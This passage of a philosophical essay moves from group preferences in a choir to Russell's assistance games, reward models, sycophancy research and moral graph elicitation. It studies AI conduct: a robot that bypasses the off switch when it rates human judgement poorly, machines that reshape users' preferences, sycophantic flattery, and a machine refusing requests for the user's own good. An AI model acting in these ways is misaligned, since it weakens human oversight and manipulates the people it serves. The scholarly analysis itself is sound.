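Some people reject the assumption about the group. Suppose Jane and Omar want the only solo equally, would sing it equally well, and have equal weights. The sum is the same whether Jane gets it, Omar gets it, or they toss a coin. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a coin toss is fairer and that a group may reasonably prefer it. Harsanyi's defender can redescribe the outcomes, as with the twenty pounds for studying Euclid, so that "losing the solo in a fair toss" and "losing it to the conductor's favourite" count as different outcomes.

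The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the members. They can't be torn between options, as the lawyer and clarinettist was, or give anything absolute priority, and they must agree about probabilities. Suppose Jane and Omar both want the choir to enter a competition, Jane because she is sure it will win and go on tour, and Omar because he is sure it will lose and stop being so ambitious. They agree on the choice, but each would hate the outcome the other expects. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. It would probably end if Jane and Omar talked, and it is hard to see why a choir should be bound by it.

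The theorem does not require the members to be selfish. If every singer wanted only that the choir sing well, the sum would rank options by how well the choir sang, and a shared purpose would cause no trouble. Mixed motives are harder to handle. Suppose Jane prefers Bach to Brahms by 1 point and Omar prefers Brahms by 1.5. A third singer, Ravi, has no preference of his own between the two but wants Jane, by 1 point, to get what she wants. Brahms would win by 1.5 to 1 without Ravi, but including him makes Bach win by 2 to 1.5, so Jane's taste has in effect counted twice.

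Ronald Dworkin criticised utilitarians for this kind of double counting and wanted to exclude preferences about what other people get. A choir committee that followed his advice would have to decide whether to count Ravi's wish that *we* sing well, which is partly about thirty-nine other people. Counting every such wish would give popular singers extra weight, but counting none would exclude the shared purpose along with the favouritism. To distinguish the two, the committee needs some idea of what the choir is for.

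### Working out what "well" means

In September, most of the singers think singing the *St John Passion* well means singing the right notes in tune. Then they reach the crowd scenes, where they sing as a mob demanding the death of Jesus. The text, from John's Gospel, calls the mob "the Jews". One singer says such words have fed hatred for centuries and wants to cut them. Another says a performance with cuts would misrepresent Bach and let the audience off too lightly. A third points to an earlier chorale, in which the same voices ask who has struck Jesus and reply "I, I and my sins". She thinks that in this work the blame falls on the people singing, and that they should perform it so that listeners can hear this.

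After several weeks of argument, the choir keeps the text, sings the crowd scenes as savagely as it can and the chorale very quietly, and arranges a talk before the concert. By spring, "singing it well" includes making the audience recognise the mob's voices in the chorale, which nobody wanted in September because nobody had thought of it.

This resembles Jane's own attempt to learn to love music, except that she could rely on teachers who already heard what she hoped to hear. The choir's members had no such teachers and had to work out the ideal as they went along. They also had to give each other reasons, since a singer who said only "I'd rather cut it" would have given the others nothing to think about.

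*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about fitting AI systems and institutions to what people value, argues that preference models handle this kind of argument badly. When people disagree about free speech, one side may say that it helps a democracy find the truth, and the other that harmful speech threatens people's dignity and safety. A preference model records only that one group ranks free speech above moderation and the other does the reverse, just as it would record a disagreement about ice cream. It also handles change over time badly, recording the move from accepting slavery to rejecting it as one ranking followed by another, with no sign that the second was an improvement.

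Edelman and colleagues suggest ways to tell whether a change in values is an improvement. A new value may correct an error or omission in an old one. Or, when two values conflict, a broader one may explain when each should come first. For example, respect for the person one is talking to can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. The choir's solution passes this second test fairly well. Faithfulness to Bach and decency towards listeners seemed to conflict, and the third singer found a reading of the work that served both.

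A preference theorist can reply that the argument changed forty people's preferences and that the committee should add them up again in the spring. This description is accurate, and Edelman and colleagues concede that preference models can technically represent much of social life. The difficulty is deciding which set of preferences to act on. If the committee had held a vote in September, on a form offering "complete" or "with cuts", it would have accurately recorded what the singers wanted but ended the discussion that showed them something better. Edelman and colleagues describe a similar effect in schools, where debate turns to raising test scores and people never express the goal of producing creative or well-rounded citizens.

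But argument can also go wrong. The most persistent singers may have worn the others down, and a choir that believes it has made progress may have lost the members who disagreed. Whether the new ideal was an improvement depends on whether the third singer was right about the chorale. Her persuading the others is some evidence that she was right, provided they felt free to say no.

### Interests that nobody has

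Individualists are most worried about what people do in the name of a group. Suppose the committee proposes to drop singers over seventy "for the good of the choir". Someone should ask who would be better off. The remaining singers and the audience might be, and the committee can weigh their gain against the older singers' loss. But if the committee replies that the change would benefit the choir but no particular person, the older singers have good reason to object.

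A group can end up with a commitment that none of its members wants, and we don't have to believe in a collective spirit to accept this. Suppose the choir will perform the *Passion* only if the singers are ready, the money will cover an orchestra and the hall is large enough. A committee of three votes on each condition.

| | Singers ready | Money enough | Hall large enough | Should perform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
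| Jane | yes | yes | no | no |
| Omar | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ravi | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so a committee that reasons from its collective answers will go ahead, even though all three members think it shouldn't. Christian List and Philip Pettit have used puzzles of this type to argue that a group whose decisions are to follow from its stated reasons can't always follow its members' views on those decisions. They take this to show that groups can be agents in their own right. It doesn't show that the choir has an interest in performing, and a sensible committee would notice the result and go back to discussing the hall.

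Harsanyi's theorem can't settle whether groups have interests of their own, because it assumes the Pareto principle, which rules such interests out. If every member is indifferent between two options, the principle requires the choir to be indifferent too. An individualist who accepts the principle needs a reason for it, and the best one may be that a choir can't suffer or enjoy anything, so nothing can be good or bad for it in the way things are for someone who can.

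That reason leaves room for much of what Taylor wanted to protect. Suppose all forty singers lose interest and the choir disbands after a century of Easter concerts. Some people would feel that something worth keeping had gone, even if no former member missed it. They needn't believe that the choir has suffered, because the tradition of singing could be good, as the Vermeer's serenity is, without being good *for* the choir. Whether forty people who have lost interest ought to continue it is a further question, which they would have to discuss.

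## Russell's proposal: machines that learn human preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that engineers should design AI systems to work out what people want from what they say and do. A machine helping a choir, for example, would have to infer what the singers wanted, which they might understand better themselves after talking it over. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) traces the idea to a journey on the Paris metro in 2014, when Russell was on his way to rehearse with a choir he had joined as a tenor. He was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when it struck him that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience".

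Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, made preferences the aim instead. People care about things they will never experience, such as what becomes of their grandchildren, so the change is a real one. The book offers designers three principles:

- The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
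- Its evidence about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Russell contrasts his proposal with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He imagines a household robot that has to feed hungry children, finds the fridge empty and cooks the cat. The robot's objective covers nutrition but not the family's affection for the cat.

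Russell uses "preference" to cover everything "from pizza to paradise", and he avoids the word "values" because it suggests moral judgements. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in full detail, and then saying which life they would prefer. In a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell describes the objects of preference as lotteries over complete futures. Because people rank whole lives, their preferences can reflect the shape of a life as well as the quality of each moment.

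Russell also separates preferences from choices. A school-leaver choosing between becoming a librarian and a coal miner knows too little about either life for her choice to settle which she prefers. Her choice is evidence of a preference, not the preference itself. Russell still thinks that a preference that could never affect any choice, even a hypothetical one, would probably be meaningless.

The two films would not help Jane, the music student. As Russell says, the viewer's answer depends on who the viewer is now, and Jane has not yet learned to hear what the concerts offer.

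### The assistance game

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns rewards, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from behaviour. Russell points out two problems with using the inverse method to build a helper. First, a robot that watches him make coffee every morning should learn that he wants coffee, but it could end up wanting coffee itself. Second, the usual algorithms assume that people act as they would if nobody were watching, but a surgeon with a student beside her slows down and explains what she is doing.

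Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues dealt with both problems in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which describes what Russell now calls an assistance game, played by a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward function, but both players receive the human's reward. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell notes that the robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own.

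In his simplest example, a woman called Harriet and a robot called Robbie make paperclips and staples. Harriet's values for one paperclip and one staple add up to a dollar, but as far as Robbie can tell, a paperclip could be worth anything from nothing to a dollar. Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose she values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55. On her own she would make two staples, worth $1.10, rather than one of each, worth $1. But if she makes two staples, Robbie will make 90 more, for a total worth $50.60. If she makes one of each, Robbie will make 50 more of each, for a total worth $51. So she makes one of each. An algorithm based on the assumption that she was working alone would wrongly infer that she valued the two equally.

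The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the general result that behaviour that is best in isolation is not best in the game. Harriet, for example, does better by teaching. Solving larger games had taken a great deal of computation, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the human's knowledge of the reward to cut the complexity by an exponential factor. Teaching also emerged in the paper's larger games, and the robot achieved more for the human by interpreting her actions as lessons.

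### Why uncertainty makes a machine defer

Russell's main argument for the second principle concerns the off switch. Suppose Robbie can book Harriet a hotel. Robbie estimates that the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −40 and +60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. Doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie could also explain the plan and let Harriet stop it. She has a 40 per cent chance of disliking the hotel and switching Robbie off, which is worth 0. Otherwise she lets the plan go ahead, which is worth 30 on average. Letting her decide is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than booking at once.

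Waiting is better because Robbie learns from Harriet's decision. If Robbie were certain that the hotel was worth exactly 10 to her, waiting would also be worth 10, and asking would gain nothing. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), where the argument first appeared, contrasts a person pressing the switch with lightning cutting the power. The robot would learn nothing about its plan from the lightning.

The argument relies on Harriet's judgement. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the hotel is like. If she always decided wrongly, she would block every good booking and allow every bad one, for an average value of 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Waiting is therefore worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*. This falls below 10 once *e* passes about 31 per cent, and Robbie then does better by booking without asking. Russell accepts this kind of result, since he wouldn't want a self-driving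 car to let a two-year-old switch it off on a motorway.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworked the problem so that the human sends a message about her preferences and the robot uses a statistical model to estimate her utilities. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The hotel example shows why uncertainty may not be enough, because a robot that rates Harriet's judgement low enough goes ahead while still unsure what she wants.

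How well a contemplative person fares depends on how the machine's model interprets her behaviour. If the model classifies an hour she spends reading Euclid as a lapse of judgement, the machine has less reason to defer to her.

### An evening without the film

Suppose a household machine detects a woman sitting quietly in an armchair when she could be watching a film. The machine's model contains two hypotheses, both of which give the film a utility of 3 for her. On the contemplation hypothesis, sitting has a utility of 5. On the listlessness hypothesis, sitting has a utility of 1, so she would be better off watching the film but hasn't got round to putting it on. She often seems listless, so the machine starts with a probability of 0.2 for contemplation and 0.8 for listlessness.

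The model also needs a rule connecting utilities with choices. A common one makes the probability of each option proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its utility, which reflects the assumption that people usually, but not always, choose what they prefer. On the contemplation hypothesis, the chance that she sits is *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + *e*³), or 0.88. On the listlessness hypothesis, it is *e*¹/(*e*¹ + *e*³), or 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the matching chance, then scales the results to add up to 1.

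| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance she sits | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemplation | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.65 |
| Listlessness | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.095 | 0.35 |

One quiet evening raises the probability of contemplation from 0.2 to about 0.65, and three such evenings raise it to 0.99. But suppose she has been working night shifts and only wants to rest. The designers didn't think of that, so rest has a starting probability of zero, and it stays at zero however many evenings the machine observes, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The probability the machine assigns to contemplation will still rise to almost 1.

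Russell describes the same failure with the paperclips. If Robbie rules out any value below 25 cents and Harriet's true value is 12 cents, Robbie will end up certain that it is 25 cents and stop asking permission, like a machine with a fixed objective. Russell proposes giving some probability to every logically possible preference, and letting a machine infer that some unknown factor is at work when it can't explain a choice. In 2019 he knew of no working machine that could do this.

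Adding rest to the model isn't enough either. Suppose rest has the same utilities as contemplation, 5 for sitting and 3 for the film, and each starts with a probability of 0.1. After three quiet evenings, both are just under 0.5, and a thousand more evenings wouldn't separate them, because both predict the same behaviour. But the right help differs: if she is thinking, the machine should silence the phone and leave her alone, while if she is exhausted, it might do the washing-up and suggest an early night.

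The machine could find out whether she is contemplating or needs rest by offering her a new choice, such as between a notebook and a nap. If the notebook is worth 4 and the nap 2 to someone contemplating, and the reverse to someone who needs rest, her choosing the notebook would raise the probability that she is contemplating from 0.5 to 0.88. The machine could also ask her.

The rule about mistakes is harder to correct. It treats listlessness as random error, as if a listless person usually got up and put on the film, when real listlessness keeps people in their chairs. If the chance that a listless woman sits is 0.9 instead of 0.12, the probability of contemplation stays at 0.2 after one quiet evening. The machine can't tell which rule is right from seeing her sit there. Russell recognises the problem, pointing out that the Go champion Lee Sedol didn't prefer to lose when he played a losing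 move, and that a machine needs an account of how people think before it can learn from their mistakes.

All these are flaws in the learning, since the woman has a definite preference that the machine fails to learn. A detailed enough ranking could also record the difference between contemplation and rest, because a contemplative woman ranks silence above a nap, a hard proof above an easy one, and so on for thousands of comparisons. But a human friend who hears the word "contemplation" understands most of this at once. A designer who understands the word can write down a useful hypothesis that a designer who sees only her choices may not think of.

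### When adding up rewards is enough

Russell defines preferences over whole futures, but many learning systems add up the scores that a reward function gives to each step. He says researchers first adopted the sum for mathematical convenience. In his example, Harriet could have five moments of pleasure worth 10 each, or one worth 40 and four worth nothing. She may prefer the second option, even though it adds up to 40 and the first adds up to 50.

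That example counts against adding up pleasure but not against adding up rewards, because a designer can choose rewards that aren't equal to pleasures. For example, squaring each score would give the steady sequence a total of 500 and the single peak 1,600. A stronger example needs a goal whose steps depend on each other.

Suppose the woman wants to hear the same recording of a quartet in the morning and the evening, so that she can notice what she missed. She doesn't mind whether it is recording A or recording B. The machine gets one reward for its morning choice and another for its evening choice, and the evening reward doesn't depend on the morning choice. For the rewards to express her goal, playing A twice and playing B twice must each earn a higher total than playing one of each, in either order. No choice of rewards can achieve this, because the two same-recording days together use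 the same four rewards as the two mixed days, so their combined totals are equal.

David Abel, Will Dabney and colleagues studied such cases in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of sequences of events. Rewards that depend only on the current situation and action can express many goals of each kind, but the paper proves that each kind also includes goals they can't express. It also gives efficient procedures for finding a suitable reward function or showing that none exists.

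In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues showed that summed rewards can express a person's preferences only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth condition about time. Roughly, adding the same first step to two possible futures may shrink the difference in utility between them but may not reverse their order. The woman's goal violates this condition because she prefers to spend the evening with whichever of A and B she spent the morning with.

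As with the shape of a life, a utility function over the whole history avoids this problem, so the difficulty comes from the method of scoring rather than the idea of preference. A designer can often fix it by including a record of the morning in the machine's description of the evening, but must know which parts of the past matter. This is easy with a recording, but much harder with a promise or a quarrel that somebody has forgiven. Keeping a record of everything would avoid the choice, but then no two situations would ever be the same, and the machine could learn little from one about the next.

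Another approach is to treat the reward function as evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2017 method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called inverse reward design. The machine infers what the designer probably wanted, given the situations she had in mind when she wrote the reward function, instead of taking the function literally. In experiments, this made harmful behaviour from badly written rewards less likely.

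### A machine that changes its user

In the basic assistance game, the human's reward function stays the same, but real preferences change, and a machine can change them. Russell's example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Their designers want clicks. He argues that such an algorithm can get more clicks by making its users more predictable, perhaps by pushing them towards extreme views, because it is easier to find things that predictable people will click on.

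A machine that serves preferences can have a similar incentive. Suppose the woman in the armchair currently gives a quiet evening 5 points and a quiz show 2. If the machine puts quiz shows on for ten evenings, she will come to love them and give each later one 9. Over a hundred evenings, leaving her alone produces 500 points. If each evening is scored by her preferences at the time, putting on quiz shows every night produces 10 × 2 + 90 × 9 = 830. By her current preferences, the quiz shows are worth 200.

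A machine that treated her preferences as fixed might not detect that it had changed them. It would count her new enthusiasm as evidence that she had liked quiz shows all along. Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, including Russell, showed in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

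A machine that used only her present preferences would protect her from the quiz shows but, as in Jane's case, would also block growth. Carroll and his co-authors compared eight definitions of what a machine should aim for when preferences can change. Each either allowed undesirable influence or made the machine too cautious. More data about the woman wouldn't settle whether her present or her later preferences should count. This is a flaw in the idea of serving preferences as well as in the methods for learning them.

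In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests that machines should learn people's preferences about *how* their preferences change. Many people would be happy to have their tastes changed by travel, argument or time alone to think. He calls such processes preference-neutral when nobody expects them to push a person in a particular direction, though he admits that some people will dispute the label. Jane's class isn't neutral in this sense, because she takes it hoping to come to love music. Russell also considers using machines to help people become more altruistic, and says only that this would need extreme caution.

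### Objections that better learning would not meet

Russell's critics would still have many objections even if a machine could predict everyone's preferences perfectly. In *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a review for *Nature*, Leslie (2019) rejects the book's account of intelligence. Russell calls people and machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. Leslie argues that this reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality, or skill in finding means to given ends. In extracts on the review site Book Marks, he says that intelligence belongs to a human condition that "demands continuous, critical self-reflection". He thinks the real control problem is reining in the people who build AI systems under Russell's definition.

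Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Russell, who agrees that designers should not build machines to pursue fixed objectives of their own. But in *If We Succeed* he still considers the definition reasonable for people. He distinguishes preference *update*, when someone finds out more about what she already prefers, from preference *change*, which doesn't come from such evidence. Neither category is a good description of the weeks the choir spent reflecting on what its objective should be. The singers had no existing preference about the chorale to discover, yet they changed their minds for reasons. Leslie's complaint is fair to the extent that a theory of intelligent action should account for that kind of thinking.

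In *AI and forgetting being human* (Church Times), Mark Vernon recommends the book but worries more about people than machines. He thinks the cognitive science behind AI tends to reduce intelligence to decision-making, and so leaves out the imagination of Jane Austen or Bach and the spiritual intelligence behind the visions of Hildegard and Dante. He says spiritual intelligence requires a wakeful participation in life. He fears that people who depend on machines will forget what it means to be human. Russell does say that people will need to become good at "the art of life itself", but Vernon finds little in the book about what that involves.

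In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell says that machines could learn a good deal about human preferences from novels. A machine doesn't need Dante's intelligence to predict that someone would rather read Dante than watch a film, so Vernon's account of the mind doesn't refute Russell's proposal. Vernon's worry about forgetting is more serious, because a machine that learns from people's behaviour has less to learn from once they stop reading, praying or making music.

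The philosopher John Tasioulas makes the most direct attack on the ethics. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that Russell takes it for granted that the right thing to do is whatever best fulfils human preferences overall. If so, a large enough crowd of bloodthirsty Romans could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions. Tasioulas adds that preferences may come from prejudice, false information or adaptation to oppression, and that ethics is partly about what people *should* prefer. He offers three themes for an alternative:

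- *Pluralism.* Achievement, understanding, friendship and play are distinct goods, and sometimes no choice between them is best. Teaching might suit someone better than surgery without being the single best career for them.
- *Procedures.* In diagnosing cancer, accuracy may be all that matters. In sentencing a criminal, people also care whether a fellow citizen made the decision and can answer for it.
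- *Participation.* A government could satisfy people by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. Tasioulas thinks that living well consists of succeeding at worthwhile activities, including work and self-government, and nobody can do that passively.

Russell has answers to some of this. In *Human-Compatible AI* (Gardels), he replies to a similar complaint about the variety of human values by saying that a machine could keep a separate model of each person's preferences. If it maximised the sum, a decision that affected only one community would reflect that community's outlook. Where outlooks conflict, any decision-maker, whether a machine or the United Nations, has to make trade-offs. This addresses differences between people, but not the difficulty of a person who, like the would-be lawyer or clarinettist, can't rank two careers.

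Russell suggests in *Human Compatible* that the case of the Romans can be handled by giving little or no weight to sadistic preferences. He also tells Gardels that a person's right to life outweighs a religious belief that requires killing them. Both positions are sensible, but neither follows from maximising the realisation of preferences. The first also covers too little, because a crowd that wanted an exciting afternoon and didn't care who got hurt would have no sadistic preference to discount.

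A defender of Russell can count procedures and participation as part of the outcome, as with the motive for studying Euclid, as long as people want them. Tasioulas could object that preferences don't explain why these things matter, because people want a human judge for a reason that would remain if they stopped caring.

### Tying one's own shoelaces

People ask Russell whether helpful machines would leave human beings idle and incompetent. He tells 80,000 Hours that people don't want to be enfeebled in the long run, so a machine that served their preferences would sometimes refuse to help. It might tell someone to tie their own shoelaces, as parents do when a child is old enough.

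The answer depends on Russell's broad sense of preference, which covers how people rank whole lives. A boy may want the machine to tie his laces each morning but also want to grow up able to tie them himself, and a ranking of whole lives can put the second preference first. A machine that learned from his behaviour would repeatedly see evidence for the first preference and would have to recognise it as short-sighted. It would also have to refuse when he told it to tie the laces, although the off-switch argument was supposed to show that it would defer to him.

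*Human Compatible* concedes that good design may not be enough to preserve human skills, because people might overrule machines that insist on it. Any one person may see no point in spending years learning what a machine already knows, but if everyone thinks that way, nobody will know how to run the world. Russell therefore expects the solution to be cultural rather than technical.

Russell illustrates the danger with E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a machine meets every human need and people do little but listen to lectures. He calls such a future a disaster. But suppose that after several generations nearly everyone was content with it. Under his principles, machines serve the preferences of people alive at the time, not those of long-dead designers, so they would have no reason to change anything. Russell could say that the disaster lay in ignoring what earlier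 generations wanted for their descendants. Tasioulas's simpler explanation is that people in such a world no longer do much that is worth doing.

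## Asking for values: rated answers and the moral graph

The robots in Russell's assistance games learn from anything a person does. Companies that train chatbots mostly use narrower evidence. They show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Some critics would rather interview people about what they value. The two methods differ in how much of a person's reply the machine learns from.

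### What a click records

Suppose Jane, three months into her music class, tells a chatbot that she still hears nothing in the music and asks whether to give up. In answer A, the chatbot tells her that she has given it a fair try and should spend her evenings on what she enjoys. In answer B, it asks what she had hoped to hear and suggests a slow movement to play twice. A rater reads both and clicks on A.

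Developers use many such clicks to train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The usual link between scores and clicks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A's score is *a* and B's is *b*, the probability that a rater picks A is *e*ᵃ/(*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ). The same rule connected utilities with choices for the woman in the armchair. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give A a chance of 0.5, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

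Training uses the raters' clicks to set the scores. Suppose both scores start at 0, so the formula gives A an even chance. When the rater picks A, the training program raises A's score and lowers B's, with larger changes when the formula gave that click a lower chance. In the simplest version, each score moves by 1 minus the predicted chance, which here is 0.5. The gap is now 1, and the predicted chance of a click on A rises to 0.73. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the scores settle about 1 apart. A real reward model calculates each score from the answer's words, so every adjustment also changes the scores of similar answers. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

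A score gap of 1 could mean that a hundred people all lean slightly towards A, or that 73 would always pick A and 27 would always pick B. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell a mild shared leaning from a firm disagreement.

The click also doesn't record the rater's reason. Suppose a nurse, a student and a retired teacher all picked A. The nurse thinks nobody should feel guilty about dropping a hobby, the student likes short answers, and the teacher thought B talked down to Jane. Later, a patient asks the chatbot whether to give up painful exercises after a knee operation. The nurse would want it to urge him on, the student would want it to be brief, and the teacher would want it to treat him as an adult. Their clicks were identical, so the reward model can't learn from them which of these responses to favor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that a machine is unlikely to extend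 people's preferences to new cases in ways they would endorse unless it models why they have those preferences.

More clicks would help, for example if a developer showed the student two answers that differ only in length. But there are endless possible comparisons, and Edelman and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose which ones to ask about. To find out whether a person values integrity, one might ask about telling a painful truth or keeping a promise under pressure. A designer who didn't already understand integrity wouldn't know to ask these questions.

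However, raters' instructions usually ask which answer is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful, rather than which one they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that developers misdescribe the method when they say it aligns a chatbot with human preferences. The nurse is judging the answers against a standard, and her choice is evidence of what that standard requires. If so, the method doesn't assume that an answer is good because someone prefers it, and the objection about explanation doesn't apply to it. But the reward model receives only her verdict, not the standard she used.

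The distinction also affects what a developer can conclude from counting clicks. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers show how many people would enjoy it, but not whether a company should offer it. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, counting their votes will train the chatbot to treat the insult as harmless.

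### Ninety-four papers

Few researchers working on making AI systems follow human values explain what they mean by values. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers in the field and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent of the papers, while 9 per cent based values on principles. Utility maximisation was used in 87 per cent, explicitly or implicitly. Only 29 papers gave the number of people who had rated answers, which was usually under a hundred, and some used language models as raters instead.

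Some of these figures are less surprising given how the team chose its papers. They started from four influential papers on training with human feedback and collected others, from 2016 to 2024, that cited them. Papers in that tradition use preferences, and Smart and colleagues accept that utility maximisation is built into the method. The 82 and 87 per cent therefore apply to one large branch of the field as it stood two years ago. The 79 per cent is more informative, because a paper can use the method and still define values, and the team had already discarded papers that mentioned values only in passing.

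Two members of the team read each paper. They agreed 85.5 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, and 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. They agreed only 52.8 per cent of the time on whether it treated values as "thin" (purely instrumental and calculating) or "thick" (described in their social setting), so their finding that just 3 per cent of the papers were thick carries little weight. The team reports an average agreement of about 85 per cent, but the fifteen rates it lists average about 70.

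A researcher can improve a reward model without a theory of value, just as an engineer can improve a thermometer without a theory of comfort. But it is a problem to describe the result as alignment with human values. Some researchers are careful not to do this. The developers who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, quoted by Smart and colleagues, wrote that they had aligned it with a specific group of people, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

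### Liking an answer and standing by it

Jane might click on A tonight but be glad in June that somebody had shown her B. Research on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users or agree with them, offers some indirect evidence about how often immediate ratings mislead. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than other answers. The difference was the same whether they considered hypothetical situations or chatted with a live system.

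In an experiment described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice. Recording only which assistant they chose would not have shown that their choice had little to do with usefulness.

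However, participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) liked a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary version, if there was any difference. This may be because companies have already adjusted their chatbots to the amount of flattery users like. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of ratings and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. The differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate and therefore wasn't flattery.

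So ratings probably reward some flattery, though less than we'd expect if users were simply vain. These results show what people liked during a conversation or soon after it. To learn whether people endorse their ratings on reflection, researchers could go back to them months later, explain what the advice had led to, and ask again. Even that wouldn't settle Jane's case, because by June she may have come to love music, and we would again have to decide which Jane to believe.

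### From an interview to a graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose asking people about values instead of answers. Their method, moral graph elicitation, begins with a difficult request to a chatbot. In one example, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. A participant tells an interviewer what the chatbot should consider in its reply. The interviewer is also a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.

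Participants often begin with a slogan or a rule, such as "Abortion is murder". The interviewer then asks what good the rule protects, when they have acted on it, or what someone they admire would look out for in such a situation. These questions are meant to find out what participants pay attention to when making a meaningful choice, one that bears on the kind of person they are.

The interview collects only what people value for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because she cherishes it, while the restaurant being open is merely necessary. The interviewer records the participant's values on a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant can edit. Two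 people who both say they value honesty may end up with different cards, because one attends to how strong the evidence is for what he says and the other to whether her words feel true to who she is.

Next, to find out how the values fit together, GPT-4 writes short stories, each about someone who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another. Participants read three stories and say whether the person in each became wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value makes the old one unnecessary in that situation, because it captures what was really important about the old one or balances it against something else that matters. If most people who judge a story say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the situation.

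To find the wisest values for a situation, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. Suppose three values each have an arrow to "offer several viewpoints", which in turn has an arrow to "help her put her own view into words". If we only counted arrows, offering viewpoints would rank first, by three to one. In PageRank, each value starts with the same score, say 1, and passes a share of its total, usually 85 per cent, to the value its arrow points to. Offering viewpoints gets 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55. Helping her find her own words gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55, or about 4.02, so it ranks first.

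Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to hiring by asking everyone to name the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals. The method works only if "wiser than" is transitive, because the people who prefer offering viewpoints to reassurance may never have compared reassurance with helping the girl find her own words.

### What the trial found

The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three deliberately divisive requests: the girl's question, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one from somebody asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. Most people finished in about 15 minutes, and 97 per cent produced a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

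Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants said they felt well represented. The researchers also showed people where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought its position was fair. About 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values. Similar groups took part in an online process where people submit and vote on short statements, and they gave lower ratings on every comparable question.

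These results are encouraging because people with fixed views on abortion could easily have felt that the interviewer had twisted their words, yet those whose first replies were more ideological felt just as well represented. However, the researchers designed the process they were assessing, and an OpenAI programme on democratic input supported their work. People who had just spent fifteen minutes with an attentive interviewer may also have judged the process generously.

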